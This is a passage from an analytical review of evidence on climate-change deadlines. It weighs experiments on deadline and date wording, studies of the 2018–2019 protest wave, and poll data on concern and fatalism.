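In November 2013, five years before the IPCC report, the political scientists Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro made something close to the missing comparison. For *Discounting or Ideology*, they paid 801 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, 50 cents each to read a short text and answer questions. Everybody read that many experts think the world is close to a tipping point beyond which climate change may be irreversible. Some versions of the text gave no time limit, and the rest added that action was necessary "immediately", "within 1 year" or "within 10 years". About half the participants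 read about taxing emissions, which stressed the cost of action, and the others read about preventing extreme weather, which stressed the benefit.

This experiment tested action deadlines and, unlike Kohl and Stenhouse's, included a group that read no deadline. Reading a deadline made no detectable difference to people's willingness to cut their own emissions, or to their support for a cap on emissions and more federal spending on climate change.

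That is discouraging for anyone who thinks a date adds force to a warning, but the test had weaknesses. With about 200 people for each time limit, Bolsen and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or larger, more than three times the average for climate messages. In their tables, they also treat the time limits as steps on a single scale, which would hide much of the effect if a one-year deadline had motivated people but an immediate one and a ten-year one had not. Participants also read that scientists do not know exactly when the tipping point will come, so they might reasonably have wondered where the "1 year" came from.

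People's politics mattered far more than the date of the deadline. On a seven-point scale, the gap between an extreme liberal and an extreme conservative was about 3.3 points for federal spending, 3.4 for the emissions cap and 1.8 for personal action. Conservatives were also more supportive of spending when the deadline was further away. Bolsen and colleagues describe the same pattern for the emissions cap, but it was too weak to rule out chance, and it was weaker still for personal action. Only one of the three results is reliable, so the evidence is thin, but it fits the claim by Asayama and colleagues that alarming deadlines appeal to people who are already worried and put others off.

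The study also tested whether impatient people need nearer deadlines. Participants chose between a hypothetical $250 now and $410 in a year, and about half took the smaller sum. Deadlines had no more effect on one group than on the other. Bolsen and colleagues say that people who discount the future heavily were less willing to act on climate change overall, but their description of the method applies that label to the people who chose to wait for the larger sum. If that description is right, the people who took the money now were more willing to act.

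Bolsen and colleagues changed only the time limit and found no effect, while Kohl and Stenhouse changed a whole article and found one. This doesn't establish that the effect came from the rest of the article rather than the deadline, because the study by Bolsen and colleagues was too small and was done before "12 years" became a movement's slogan.

### "By 2030" or "in 7 years"

How campaigners word a deadline matters slightly. Tetik and Faro (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, compared giving a date with giving the time left for the same interval. They first looked at 24 years of online climate news and found that 93% of the articles gave a date, so the "12 years" headlines of 2018 were unusual in giving the time left.

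They then ran several experiments in which people read about an environmental threat in one of the two wordings. For the first three rows of the table, people rated how long the remaining time felt, from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long).

| What the message forecast | People | What Tetik and Faro measured | Time-left wording | Date wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Amazon becomes a savannah by 2064, or in 41 years | about 400 | How long the time felt | 2.17 | 2.46 |
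| Andean bears face extinction by 2063, or within 40 years | half of 800 | How long the time felt | 2.11 | 2.60 |
| Andean bears have a healthy population by 2063, or within 40 years | the other half | How long the time felt | 4.23 | 4.31 (no reliable difference) |
| Drought displaces 700 million people by 2030, or in 7 years | 150 | Which wording seemed more urgent | 53% | 24% |
| The same drought forecast, as a phone notification | 23,035 | Share who clicked | 2.5% | 1.9% |
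| Andean bears go extinct by 2062, in either wording | 295 | Share who chose the bears' charity | 54% | 41% |

The phone notifications are the most valuable test because they went to ordinary users of a news app, not people filling in a survey. Out of every 1,000 users, about six more clicked when the message said "in 7 years". Almost 98% ignored the notification whichever wording they got. A click also shows only that somebody wanted to read about the drought, who may then have closed the article feeling worse and done nothing.

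Faro gives slightly different figures in London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*, which describes the longer version he and Tetik submitted to a journal. He puts the test at around 20,000 readers and the increase in engagement from the time-left wording at 25%. The percentages in the table imply an increase closer to a third, but they are rounded, which could explain most of the gap. By then the project had grown from five online experiments to eight. The *Journal of Consumer Research* has since published the longer version as *The Final Countdown*, according to King's Business School's *Is that the time* (2026).

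Participants in the donation test chose between a charity that protects Andean bears and one that protects leatherback turtles. The researchers promised to give $100 of their own funds, not the participants', to the choice of one person picked at random. The wording affected which animal people wanted to help, but the test couldn't show whether it would lead them to give more in total, because they could only choose one charity over the other. The 13-point difference is also imprecise because the test had only 295 participants, and the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 24 points.

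Tetik and Faro think that time-left wording works by making people feel that time is counting down towards something they dread. The effect seems to reverse for pleasant events. In one of their experiments, people imagined either paying or receiving $3,500 in October 2023, five months away. Of those who imagined paying, 62% said that "in 5 months" made it feel closer than the date did, compared with 42% of those who imagined receiving the money. Sirwani, Sokolova and Shu, in *When ‘year’ feels near*, likewise found that an interval feels longer when people read its length than when they read the year. Their evidence came from whiskey auctions and seven experiments, none of which involved a looming threat.

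So dread seems to matter, but the two sets of findings aren't fully consistent. If good things simply feel further off when people read the time left instead of the date, the healthy bears should have seemed more distant "in 40 years" than "in 2063". But they seemed equally distant with either wording. Perhaps people don't look forward to a stable bear population as they do to $3,500.

A more basic limitation of the climate deadline experiments is that no participants read a warning without a deadline. Stating the time left could work better than stating the date, yet both could work worse than giving no deadline. The findings can therefore help campaigners decide how to word a deadline, but not whether to give one.

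The experiments also used dates when a harm was forecast to occur, whereas "12 years to act" is a deadline for action. People may hurry when either date feels closer, but a closer deadline for action may also make them notice how little time they have for the work. Tetik and Faro report what people clicked on and which charity they chose, but not whether they thought action would succeed, so their results can't separate those two reactions.

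The Climate Clock shows the time left, updated every second, and on this evidence that is the better wording. However, nobody has shown that a ticking display adds to the effect. The shortest interval before any of these environmental threats was seven years, while the clock has less than three years left in October 2026.

### Frightening people without a deadline

Climate deadlines usually come with frightening forecasts. If the forecasts affect people on their own, the date may account for little of the effect, whether good or bad.

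In *The limits of alarm* (2026), Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia varied how bad the forecast was while keeping the date fixed. In April 2024 they showed 3,019 people in Spain a graph of global temperature up to 2100. Each person saw one of six forecasts, chosen at random. In the mildest, warming stopped at 1.5°C and extreme weather became 15% more common. In the worst, warming reached 4°C and extreme weather became three times as common. Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how much they supported state funding for renewable power plants, electric cars or better-insulated buildings, and how willing they would be to accept higher taxes to pay for it.

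The answers hardly changed from one future to the next. People were more willing to support state funding than to pay higher taxes, but those who expected 4°C of warming were not reliably more willing to do either than those who expected 1.5°C.

A year later the researchers told 3,997 people that warming would reach 2.5°C, and varied which disaster, if any, they said would become more likely. Mentioning torrential rain, floods or heatwaves had no significant effect compared with naming no disaster. Mentioning wildfires or droughts had some effect, but in inconsistent directions.

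Small samples again limit what the null results can show. In the first experiment, about 330 people saw each future for any one policy, so the experiment would probably have missed a typical effect of 0.08 standard deviations. Rodon and colleagues can still rule out the idea that a bad enough forecast shocks people into paying. They also suggest that 2100 may have been too far away to feel urgent, which would help the case for deadlines. Their experiments can't test this explanation because everybody saw the same end date. A test would have to vary both the year and the severity.

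Describing climate change in stronger words worked no better than giving worse forecasts. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested a well-studied message, that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are changing the climate. They gave some people a longer version, which added that 88% of the IPCC authors in a survey considered climate change a crisis. With 10,527 participants, the experiment was large enough to detect effects smaller than 0.1 standard deviations.

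The basic message corrected people's idea of what scientists think by 0.47 standard deviations, a large effect for a single sentence. It moved their own beliefs by only 0.06 to 0.10 and their worry by about 0.05, and it did not directly raise support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" did not increase these effects.

One reason it might not is that most participants had already gathered that scientists were alarmed, so they had little left to learn from the extended message. Before reading anything, they underestimated the 97% figure by 12 points on average, but the 88% figure by only four. An audience that has heard the climate deadline many times may likewise have little to learn from hearing it again. People who have never heard of a threat might react more strongly.

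Frightening messages seem to get people to share information. When Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested many messages side by side in 63 countries, gloomy ones increased the sharing of climate information but not action that took effort. Making the threat feel psychologically closer strengthened people's beliefs most, a result Tetik and Faro cite in support of their own approach. In theory, a date should make the threat feel closer, but this result is about belief, and the case for deadlines depends on their effect on action.

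Fear may do less than social relevance to make people share climate news. Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, compared 17 approaches to motivating climate action among 7,624 participants. Some made the issue feel relevant, some asked people to think about the future, and some tried to convince them that their actions would help. Approaches that stressed social relevance increased people's desire to share news articles the most.

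Even frightening people reliably is hard. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), an experiment with 1,654 participants, some people read a personalised letter from somebody living in the future, or from a child of the future. Neither letter significantly changed fear, hope, guilt or motivation. The child's letter left readers slightly less relaxed about the future, but that could be due to chance. The experiment measured the effect of two letters on five emotions, and if those ten comparisons were independent, about two in five such experiments would produce at least one false positive.

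Witte's model and the usual case for deadlines both depend on a warning changing how people feel. If people feel much as they did before, they have no new fear to act on or suppress. Most messages are too weak to change feelings much, which would explain why so many of these experiments find neither the mobilisation that supporters expect nor the paralysis that critics expect.

Hopeful messages are no more effective. In *Hopium or empowering hope*, a meta-analysis of experiments that tried to raise hope, the average effect on climate engagement is also 0.08 standard deviations. Two experiments with long, involved exercises had a much larger effect, 0.49. Another two, which explained how the reader could personally contribute, had an effect of about 0.18, though that result was borderline. Replacing a countdown with a hopeful message would probably change less than people on either side of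 the argument imagine, though giving people more than a few sentences might change more.

### Do frightening messages backfire on the right?

An average near zero can hide opposite reactions, with some people spurred on and others annoyed. Rodon and colleagues mention an American study by Scharks (2016), which found that frightening climate messages provoked reactance among right-leaning people, and that this reduced their support for climate policy. Reactance is the irritation people feel, and the counterarguments they think up, when they suspect that somebody is pushing them around. Conservatives in Bolsen and colleagues' experiment preferred distant deadlines. Together, these findings make it plausible that urgency can reduce a campaigner's support on the right.

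Neither a study in Spain nor a 27-country test found that climate messages worked less well on the right. In Spain, people on the left supported climate policies more than people on the right, but a worse forecast didn't affect the two groups differently. In the 27-country test, both messages worked better among right-leaning people and among those with little trust in climate scientists, perhaps because they had more to learn about what scientists think.

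Rodon and colleagues note that climate change is less of a party matter in Spain than in some other countries. A deadline may therefore annoy conservatives in countries where opposing climate policy is part of being conservative, and make little difference to them elsewhere. If so, the reaction depends as much on who adopts a deadline as on the deadline itself. Sanders's "11 years" came from a left-wing presidential candidate, and a Republican voter who disliked it may have been reacting to him. None of these experiments tested whether the speaker matters by attributing the same deadline to a politician, a scientist and a protester.

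Some evidence also supports critics who worry that alarming messages paralyse people. Rodon and colleagues cite O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009), who found that strong appeals to fear can leave people feeling unable to act, and that more moderate messages may engage them better. The deadline article in Kohl and Stenhouse's experiment did not have this paralysing effect, at least during the survey.

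### Hearing it for years

Most of these experiments gave people a single message and questioned them soon afterwards. Outside the laboratory, someone who was 16 in October 2018 may have come across the deadline hundreds of times before turning 24, in classrooms, on placards and in jokes. Repetition might weaken or strengthen the effect, and testing a single message once can't show which.

In the 27-country test, messages had less effect on people who already knew them well, which suggests that a slogan may lose force as it spreads. But Geiger and colleagues didn't assign familiarity at random, and people who know a climate message well tend to differ from others in many ways. They may already have held firmer views.

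Repeating a date in the news doesn't guarantee that people learn it, either. The IPCC's later assessment report said that global emissions had to peak by 2025 to leave a realistic chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Researchers at the University of East Anglia asked British members of parliament, and the public in Britain and three other countries, which year the panel had given. Many MPs and members of the public overestimated how much time was left, according to the Tyndall Centre's *MPs and public overestimate time left for climate action, study finds*. Because participants in an experiment have just read the deadline, an effect that depends on knowing the date will be smaller outside the laboratory.

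Researchers do sometimes check whether an effect lasts. In *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, Goldwert and Vlasceanu invited other teams to submit messages that might get Americans to campaign, write to politicians or donate. They analysed whether the messages worked and how long the effects lasted. The submissions show what specialists now think is worth trying. One team told people that growing numbers of Americans were angry about inaction. Another appealed to the purity of the country's landscapes. A third described successful campaigns, such as those of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, and told people that taking part would make them happier and bring them friends.

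The most alarming of these messages presented climate change as the biggest threat to health this century. It told people that burning fossil fuels would cause between 4.4 and 7 million deaths from 2010 to 2050, then explained what individuals and groups could do about it. That is close to what Witte recommended. Another message gave 2030 as the start of a ban on new petrol and diesel cars, so the date marked a remedy rather than a disaster. A campaign could do the same, because a policy with a date gives people something to demand and a way to see whether they got it.

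### After the date has passed

None of these experiments follows people past a deadline, so none can confirm or refute the cry-wolf effect. Kohl and Stenhouse ran the experiment that comes closest to the slogan of 2018, but the deadline they asked about was still about nine years off. A deadline could raise support for climate policy in 2021 and still reduce scientists' credibility somewhat in 2031, and their experiment could not have detected the later loss.

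The end of a 12-year countdown is hard to study partly because researchers have to wait for it, keep in touch with participants and find the money to question them again. They could get a quicker answer by showing people an old warning whose date has passed. Half the participants would read about the expired deadline and half about something else, then everyone would read a new dated warning and say how much they believed it. The same experiment could test whom people blame by attributing the old date to a scientist in one version and to a newspaper in another.

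She would also need to find out what people thought the old deadline meant. Some may have expected catastrophe by 2030, and others only a milestone for cutting emissions. If the experiment averaged the two groups together, it might find a small loss of trust overall and miss a large one among the people who had taken the headlines literally.

Tetik and Faro have unintentionally started such an experiment. They sent 23,035 people a forecast that drought would displace 700 million people by 2030. In 2031, if the news app still has those users, someone could ask them how the forecast turned out and whether they would believe another one.

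## Did people mobilise after the deadlines of 2018?

Protest grew quickly in the year after the IPCC report. Greta Thunberg, then 15, had begun skipping school on 20 August 2018 to sit outside the Swedish parliament, and pupils in other countries copied her under the name Fridays for Future. In 2019 more than 1.4 million schoolchildren in 128 countries walked out, according to an organisers' count cited in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024). By 2021 the movement had spread to 185 countries.

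Extinction Rebellion (XR), a group that breaks the law non-violently to pressure governments, started blocking five road junctions in London on 15 April 2019. Its members mostly held them for ten days, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. The organisers claimed tens of thousands of people took part, but nobody has a reliable count.

On 1 May 2019 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency. The UK Parliament was the first national parliament to do so, according to Kenny and Geese (2025) in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*. The European Parliament and some large news organisations also began to write "crisis" or "emergency" instead of "change", according to Eide and Kunelius (2021) in *Voices of a generation*.

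The protests drew newcomers. In *Prioritizing adaptation and mitigation in the climate movement*, a survey of people at the Global Climate Strike of September 2019, 29% were at their first climate protest and another 55% had been to one to five before. Some of those earlier protests were probably strikes from the same year, so the share who had joined since 2018 may well have been higher than 29%. But the newcomers did not broaden the movement's politics much, as 79% of all the protesters surveyed placed themselves on the left and 6% on the right.

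The speed of this mobilisation counts against Gavin Schmidt's worry that a deadline would make people complacent. But governments could still put off cutting emissions while schoolchildren marched.

### Public opinion moved less

In October 2018, 47% of American voters said the IPCC report had increased their concern about climate change, and 37% said it had made no difference, according to Morning Consult's *UN report prompts increased climate concern among nearly half of voters*. Democrats were far more likely to report an increase (68%) than Republicans (28%). People can easily say yes to a question like this just because they are already worried.

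Asking the same question before and after a report is a better test. Morning Consult found that 45% of American adults were "very concerned" about climate change when the IPCC published its next major report in August 2021, up from between 38% and 42% earlier that summer. The rise was three to seven points, and the lower end could be polling error. Only 13% had heard "a lot" about the report.

Kenward and Brick followed a nationally representative British panel through the London protests. They questioned 832 people just before or as the protests began, 540 of them during the protests and 442 in the following weeks. Concern about the environment rose by 0.06 standard deviations during the protests and was 0.16 above its starting level afterwards. The later rise was small, though twice the average effect of a climate message in experiments. Almost half the panel had dropped out by then, and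 the people who stayed may have been more interested in the subject.

It's hard to say how much of that rise XR caused. The share of people who had heard of XR went from 9% to 48%, but concern did not rise reliably more among those who had just learned its name than among those who still hadn't heard of it. Some people who didn't know the name had presumably seen the blocked roads on the news without noticing who was responsible.

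Kenward and Brick also ran an experiment with 1,441 people in the first two days of the protests. Each participant saw a BBC report, a *Daily Mail* article, an XR video or an unrelated clip about Shakespeare's house. None of the coverage changed their concern about the environment. The XR video increased support for disruptive protest and made people less satisfied with the government, while the *Daily Mail* article slightly reduced willingness to take part in activism. Belief that people can solve big problems together did not change in any group, so the coverage did not make people more fatalistic.

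Kenward was a member of XR, which collected the data, but he and Brick registered most of their hypotheses before testing them, and XR published the data. They conclude that the protests probably contributed to the rise in concern but did not produce major growth in collective mobilisation. On average, people were no more willing to take part in activism afterwards, though their views had spread further apart.

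### Which deadline did the activists use?

Thunberg spoke to British MPs on 23 April 2019, during the London protests. She told them that around 2030, "10 years, 252 days and 10 hours" away, humanity would set off an irreversible chain reaction unless it had made unprecedented changes, including cutting carbon dioxide emissions by at least half. Her countdown ended at New Year 2030. The emissions cut came from the IPCC's pathways, but she presented a milestone in those pathways as the deadline for preventing the chain reaction.

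XR chose another date and demanded that Britain reach net zero by 2025, about 25 years earlier than in the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways. The British government chose 2050 and wrote it into law. The movement grew even though the pupils, XR and the government had three different targets, so Britain in 2019 is a poor example of deadlines working by giving everybody a common target.

Activists nonetheless took the science seriously. Eide and Kunelius drew on interviews conducted in 2019 and 2020 with 31 young campaigners from 23 countries. Almost all presented themselves as speaking for science, and several had read the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. A South African said that, according to the IPCC and other sources, the world was nearing a point where "we're not going to be able to stop anything" without quick action, but she didn't say what year that would be.

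These were leaders, who are more likely than ordinary marchers to have read a scientific report. Cologna, Hoogendoorn and Brick (2021) surveyed a wider group, 638 Swiss university students, in *To strike or not to strike*. Those who had joined the climate strikes tended to trust climate scientists, distrust governments, enjoy protesting, and believe that action works and that the strikes were succeeding.

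Distrust of governments combined with faith in action is what we would expect from students who were pessimistic but not fatalistic. But the survey can't show whether they joined because they thought action would work or came to think so while marching with thousands of others.

There is some evidence that protest gives people hope, including people who only watch. In *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end of the world*, an interview study in Poland, participants were most hopeful when they talked about protests such as the youth strikes, and disheartened when they talked about climate summits. But the protesters' own hope may not last. Eide and Kunelius cite research from New Zealand by Nairn, who found that some young activists started out hopeful, then burned out and withdrew.

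### Did the deadline bring people out?

Thunberg began her strike seven weeks before the IPCC published its report, so the report can't have started the school strikes, but it could still have helped them spread. Eide and Kunelius write that the movement drew key ingredients from the report, especially the call for "unprecedented" changes, though it did not emerge as a direct consequence of it.

In the most direct test, *Exposure to the IPCC special report on 1.5 °C global warming* (Ogunbode, Doran and Böhm, 2020), Norwegians who had come across the IPCC report saw climate change as a greater threat and were more concerned about it. The link was weaker on the political right, and on the far right exposure was not linked to concern.

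Doran, Ogunbode and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposure to and learning from the IPCC special report on 1.5 °C* that Norwegians who had heard of the report were more likely to support policies to limit warming, to support protests for stronger government action on the climate, and to plan to join those protests.

This is what we would see if the report had mobilised people, but we could also see it if the report had not. Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom care a lot about climate politics. Of those who care, 60% have heard of the report and 40% plan to protest. Of the rest, 30% have heard of it and 5% plan to protest. Even if hearing of the report changes nobody's plans, 28% of those who have heard of it plan to protest, compared with 18% of those who haven't. The ten-point gap appears only because people who care about climate politics are more likely both to have heard of the report and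 to plan to protest.

The figures are invented, but any survey that compares people at a single moment has this problem. A researcher can adjust for politics, age and education, but can't be sure they have adjusted for everything that makes someone both read about the climate and march. The far-right result is also ambiguous. The report may have failed to persuade those readers, or people on the far right may hear about such reports without seeking them out.

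Even if the report mobilised Norwegians, its deadline may not have been the reason. Doran and colleagues also asked people what they had learned from or about the report. Most often people gave an opinion of it, and the most common opinion was that the climate crisis was serious. Others doubted the information. A reader could form either opinion without remembering a date.

People may not remember climate dates. The best evidence comes from a survey about the IPCC's 2022 report, which said global emissions had to peak by 2025. The BBC reported this deadline as a "key finding". In late 2023, Kenny and Geese asked 100 British MPs, about 2,000 members of the British public, and the public in Canada, Chile and Germany to choose the year the report had given from six options. The table gives the percentage who chose each year.

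| Year chosen | British MPs | British public | Canada | Chile | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (correct) | 14.9 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 9.9 |
| 2030 | 30.8 | 31.8 | 30.7 | 37.3 | 26.3 |
| 2035 | 23.3 | 19.8 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 26.2 |
| 2040 | 11.8 | 11.5 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| 2045 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| 2050 | 16.3 | 19.5 | 19.8 | 13.4 | 14.8 |

Every group did worse than the roughly 17% expected from picking one of the six options at random. The mistakes weren't random. Many people chose 2050, perhaps because it is Britain's net-zero date, as Kenny and Geese suggest. Many also chose 2030, which could be because of the 2018 slogan, but 2030 is also the year of many national emissions targets and a natural choice for anybody who thinks the deadline is soon. Kenny and Geese did not ask about the 2018 report, so we can't tell from their survey which explanation is right.

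Younger people tended to choose years closer to the right one in all four countries, as did people more worried about the climate everywhere except Chile. The people most likely to strike were therefore somewhat better informed than average, and a protest movement can grow large without most of the population knowing its deadline. Still, so few people could pick out a deadline that had been in the headlines the year before that the exact year is unlikely to move public opinion much, though a general sense that time is short might.

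Other causes also mobilised people in the same months. Eide and Kunelius describe extreme weather, energised activism and scientific messages coming together in 2018 and 2019. Most of the activists in the interviews they analysed named Thunberg as an inspiration, and she had become an international celebrity within months. Without her, the report might have produced some worried headlines and far fewer strikes, though it did give her the 2030 deadline she counted down to.

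News coverage is harder to class as a rival cause, because the report helped to increase it. If the deadline put the report on front pages and that coverage led people to protest, the deadline was partly responsible even if nobody remembered it. Measuring this effect would require comparing places where the media reported the deadline with similar places where they reported only the science. Nobody seems to have done this for 2018, and because "12 years" made headlines around the world, it may no longer be possible to find places where the deadline went unreported.

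The report probably helped a movement that had already begun. The studies of 2018 and 2019 don't show how much of that effect came from its deadline rather than its other findings.

### Did the rise last?

In Britain, concern about climate change persisted during the pandemic. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Devine-Wright, Dickie and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a new threat pushes out an old one because people can worry about only so much at once. The study surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019, the month of the London protests, and again in June 2020. It found little sign that concern had fallen, and participants rated climate change as a bigger threat than COVID-19.

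Because governments banned large gatherings during the pandemic, a movement built on weekly strikes could lose momentum even while its supporters stayed just as worried about the climate.

Rising living costs did little to reduce British concern about climate change either. The New Statesman reported that 85% of people in the government's tracking survey were concerned in autumn 2021, before the worst of the cost increases, and 82% in winter 2022.

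The drop was much larger on a more personal question. The polling company Ipsos asks people whether they will be letting down future generations unless individuals like them "act now" on climate change. In early 2026 an average of 61% agreed across 31 countries, according to Ipsos' *People and Climate Change* (2026). Agreement had fallen since 2021 in all 26 of the countries polled in both years, by between 7 and 29 percentage points, and by at least 14 points in half of them.

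Yet in the same period a much bigger survey, the World Risk Poll, found more people than ever calling climate change a serious threat. In 2025 Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories for the poll, asking how serious a threat climate change is to people in their country over the next 20 years. The results below are from Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026).

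| Answer | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very serious threat | 41% | 41% | 39% | 40% |
| Somewhat serious threat | 28% | 26% | 33% | 35% |
| Not a threat | 13% | 14% | 16% | 13% |
| Don't know | 18% | 19% | 12% | 11% |

The record 75% in 2025 is the sum of the first two rows. Between 2019 and 2025, the "somewhat serious" share rose by seven points and the "don't know" share fell by seven, while the other two hardly changed. Many people who had no opinion seem to have acquired a moderate one. The share who were most worried, and so presumably most likely to protest, didn't grow.

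The rise also happened mostly in countries that Ipsos did not compare. It was concentrated in middle-income countries, above all China, which is not among the 26. Lloyd's Register Foundation warns that the Chinese interviews moved online in 2023, which could have affected the answers. The two polls moved in the same direction in high-income countries, which make up about two-thirds of the 26. There, the share of people seeing a very serious threat fell below half for the first time, to 49%.

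That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement with the Ipsos statement also fell in India, Brazil, Mexico and other middle-income countries. The polls also ask different questions. Someone in São Paulo who decides that climate change is a fairly serious threat over 20 years, and that dealing with it is the government's job, would help raise the World Risk Poll's figure and lower Ipsos's.

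### Why did the sense of duty fall?

Ipsos blames weak leadership. On average, 59% of people thought their country should do more about climate change, but only 27% thought it was a world leader on it. Slightly more people said their government had no clear plan (32%) than said it had one (30%). Ipsos thinks people are waiting for governments to go first more than they are giving up. It can cite the 52% who reject the idea that there is no point in changing their behaviour, and the fact that more people reject than accept the claim that it is already too late.

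This account is plausible, but Ipsos doesn't show that the people who lost faith in their governments are the same people who stopped feeling responsible. A weak government also doesn't obviously relieve individuals of responsibility. Thunberg, for example, distrusted governments and concluded that she should act herself.

Living costs probably matter more for this question than for general concern, because acting on climate change can cost money. Ipsos found that 74% of people were worried about rising energy prices, and that half would keep prices low even if emissions rose as a result. But in the United States, France and Italy, fewer people than a year earlier said their country was being asked to sacrifice too much for the climate. If household budgets were the main cause, that complaint would probably have become more common.

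The pandemic doesn't easily explain the fall, because it was already under way in 2021, when the Ipsos comparison starts. The pandemic could explain it only if its effects were delayed or if it had temporarily raised people's sense of duty that year. The fall is less worrying if 2021 was a peak. British concern peaked that autumn, just before the country hosted a UN climate summit, and other countries may have been unusually attentive that year too. A comparison that begins in 2021 also can't show whether people feel less responsible than they did before the deadlines of 2018.

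Critics of deadlines might also argue that agreement fell because people have heard "act now" too many times. The Ipsos statement contains those words, and someone who agreed with it in 2021 may have found them less convincing each time as emissions stayed high over the next five years. If so, agreement should have fallen most among people who had heard the most about deadlines. Ipsos did not report how much its respondents had heard, so this remains a guess.

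## How many people think it is too late, and did deadlines persuade them?

Between May 2025 and February 2026, three pollsters asked Americans whether it was too late to deal with climate change, and 9%, 16% and 21% said it was. In March 2026 a fourth pollster found that about six in ten expected the world not to do enough. The figures differ mainly because the pollsters asked different questions, some of which measure fatalism and others only pessimism. Critics of deadlines predicted fatalism, so a poll that finds widespread pessimism doesn't prove them right.

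### What each poll asked

The 21% comes from Ipsos, which asked people in 31 countries whether they agreed that "climate change is beyond our control – it's too late to do anything about it". On average, 25% agreed and 48% disagreed. The wording is very fatalistic, but it combines two claims. Someone who blames natural cycles for global warming can agree that it is beyond our control without a deadline having made him give up, because he never believed that cutting emissions would help.

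In May 2025, Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues asked 1,040 Americans whether they agreed that "it's already too late to do anything about global warming" (*Climate Change in the American Mind*, 2025). In total, 16% agreed (3% strongly), 60% disagreed and 18% didn't know.

When YouGov asked Americans in December 2025 to choose between several views on climate change, only 9% said it was already too late to avoid the worst effects. Another 40% thought people could still avoid them by drastically changing what they do, 17% thought current efforts would be enough, and 9% thought the world would avoid them without doing anything.

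YouGov's figure is the lowest, which is odd because its question should have drawn more "too late" answers than the one Leiserowitz and colleagues asked. Anyone who thinks nothing will help should also think it is too late to avoid the worst effects, but someone can think it is too late for that and still want to limit the damage. Timing doesn't explain the difference, because 11% gave YouGov the same answer in May 2025, the month of the other survey, according to YouGov's *Climate Change* (2025). The most likely reason is the format. People tend to agree when asked to agree or disagree with a single statement, while YouGov's respondents were also offered a more hopeful answer. Some of the 16% probably don't hold the view very firmly.

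In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 Americans, a quarter thought countries would together do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, while about six in ten thought they wouldn't (Kennedy and Pula, 2026, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*). The second group was pessimistic about what governments will do, but could still think it isn't too late for them to do more.

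In the Pew survey, 69% of Democrats expected countries to fall short. But among Democrats who thought climate change was doing the country at least some harm, 80% said the federal government could do a lot to reduce its effects. Many of them must have doubted that governments would act but believed that action would help.

Feeling hopeless is also different from being fatalistic. In a May 2025 survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues, 34% of Americans said global warming made them feel hopeless, about twice the share who thought it was too late. Even if everyone in the smaller group also felt hopeless, more than half of the hopeless people didn't think it was too late.

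The gloomiest result comes from Hickman and colleagues' 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". They might have meant that nothing can help, or that politicians could help but won't. The second reading fits the survey's finding that 65% thought governments were failing young people. When YouGov asked a more specific question in May 2025, 9% of Americans under 30 said it was too late, compared with 11% of all adults.

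| Where and when | What people agreed with or expected | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 countries, early 2026 | Climate change is beyond our control and it is too late to do anything | 25% | Fatalism, mixed with the view that people don't control the climate |
| United States, May 2025 | It is already too late to do anything | 16% | Fatalism |
| United States, December 2025 | It is already too late to avoid the worst effects | 9% | Giving up on one goal, which may or may not be fatalism |
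| Ten countries, ages 16 to 25, 2021 | Humanity is doomed | 56% | Could be either |
| United States, March 2026 | Countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects | About 60% | Pessimism |

### Fatalism before and after 2018

The best test of whether deadlines made people fatalistic is to ask the same question before and after October 2018, when the IPCC published its report on 1.5°C. In November 2013, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities first asked people in the United States whether it was too late. They asked again seven weeks after the report was published. The results below for 2013 to 2019 are from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change American Mind November 2019b* (2019).

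| Survey | Agree it is too late to do anything | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 14% | 62% |
| December 2018 | 14% | 66% |
| April 2019 | 12% | 64% |
| November 2019 | 12% | 66% |
| April 2022 | 17% | 61% |
| December 2022 | 14% | 61% |
| April 2023 | 13% | 66% |
| April 2024 | 12% | 63% |
| May 2025 | 16% | 60% |

The share of Americans who were fatalists was the same just after the "12 years" headlines as five years earlier. Yet between March and December 2018, the share who came across global warming in the media at least once a week rose from 20% to 34%, and the share who were very worried about it rose from 21% to 29%. The share who strongly disagreed that it was too late also rose, from 30% in 2013 to 38% in December 2018.

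This is good evidence against a large rise in fatalism, but it can't rule out a small one. The surveys had 726 respondents in 2013 and 1,114 in 2018, so sampling error could hide a real change of about three points. Nobody asked the question between those years, so fatalism could also have fallen after 2013 and then jumped back up when the report came out.

The researchers asked more often whether people felt helpless. The share who felt moderately or very helpless about global warming was 42% in 2013, 53% in October 2015, 52% in October 2017, 45% in March 2018 and 51% in December 2018. Most of the increase since 2013 happened before people were talking about 12 years, so the six-point rise during 2018 may not be due to the deadline.

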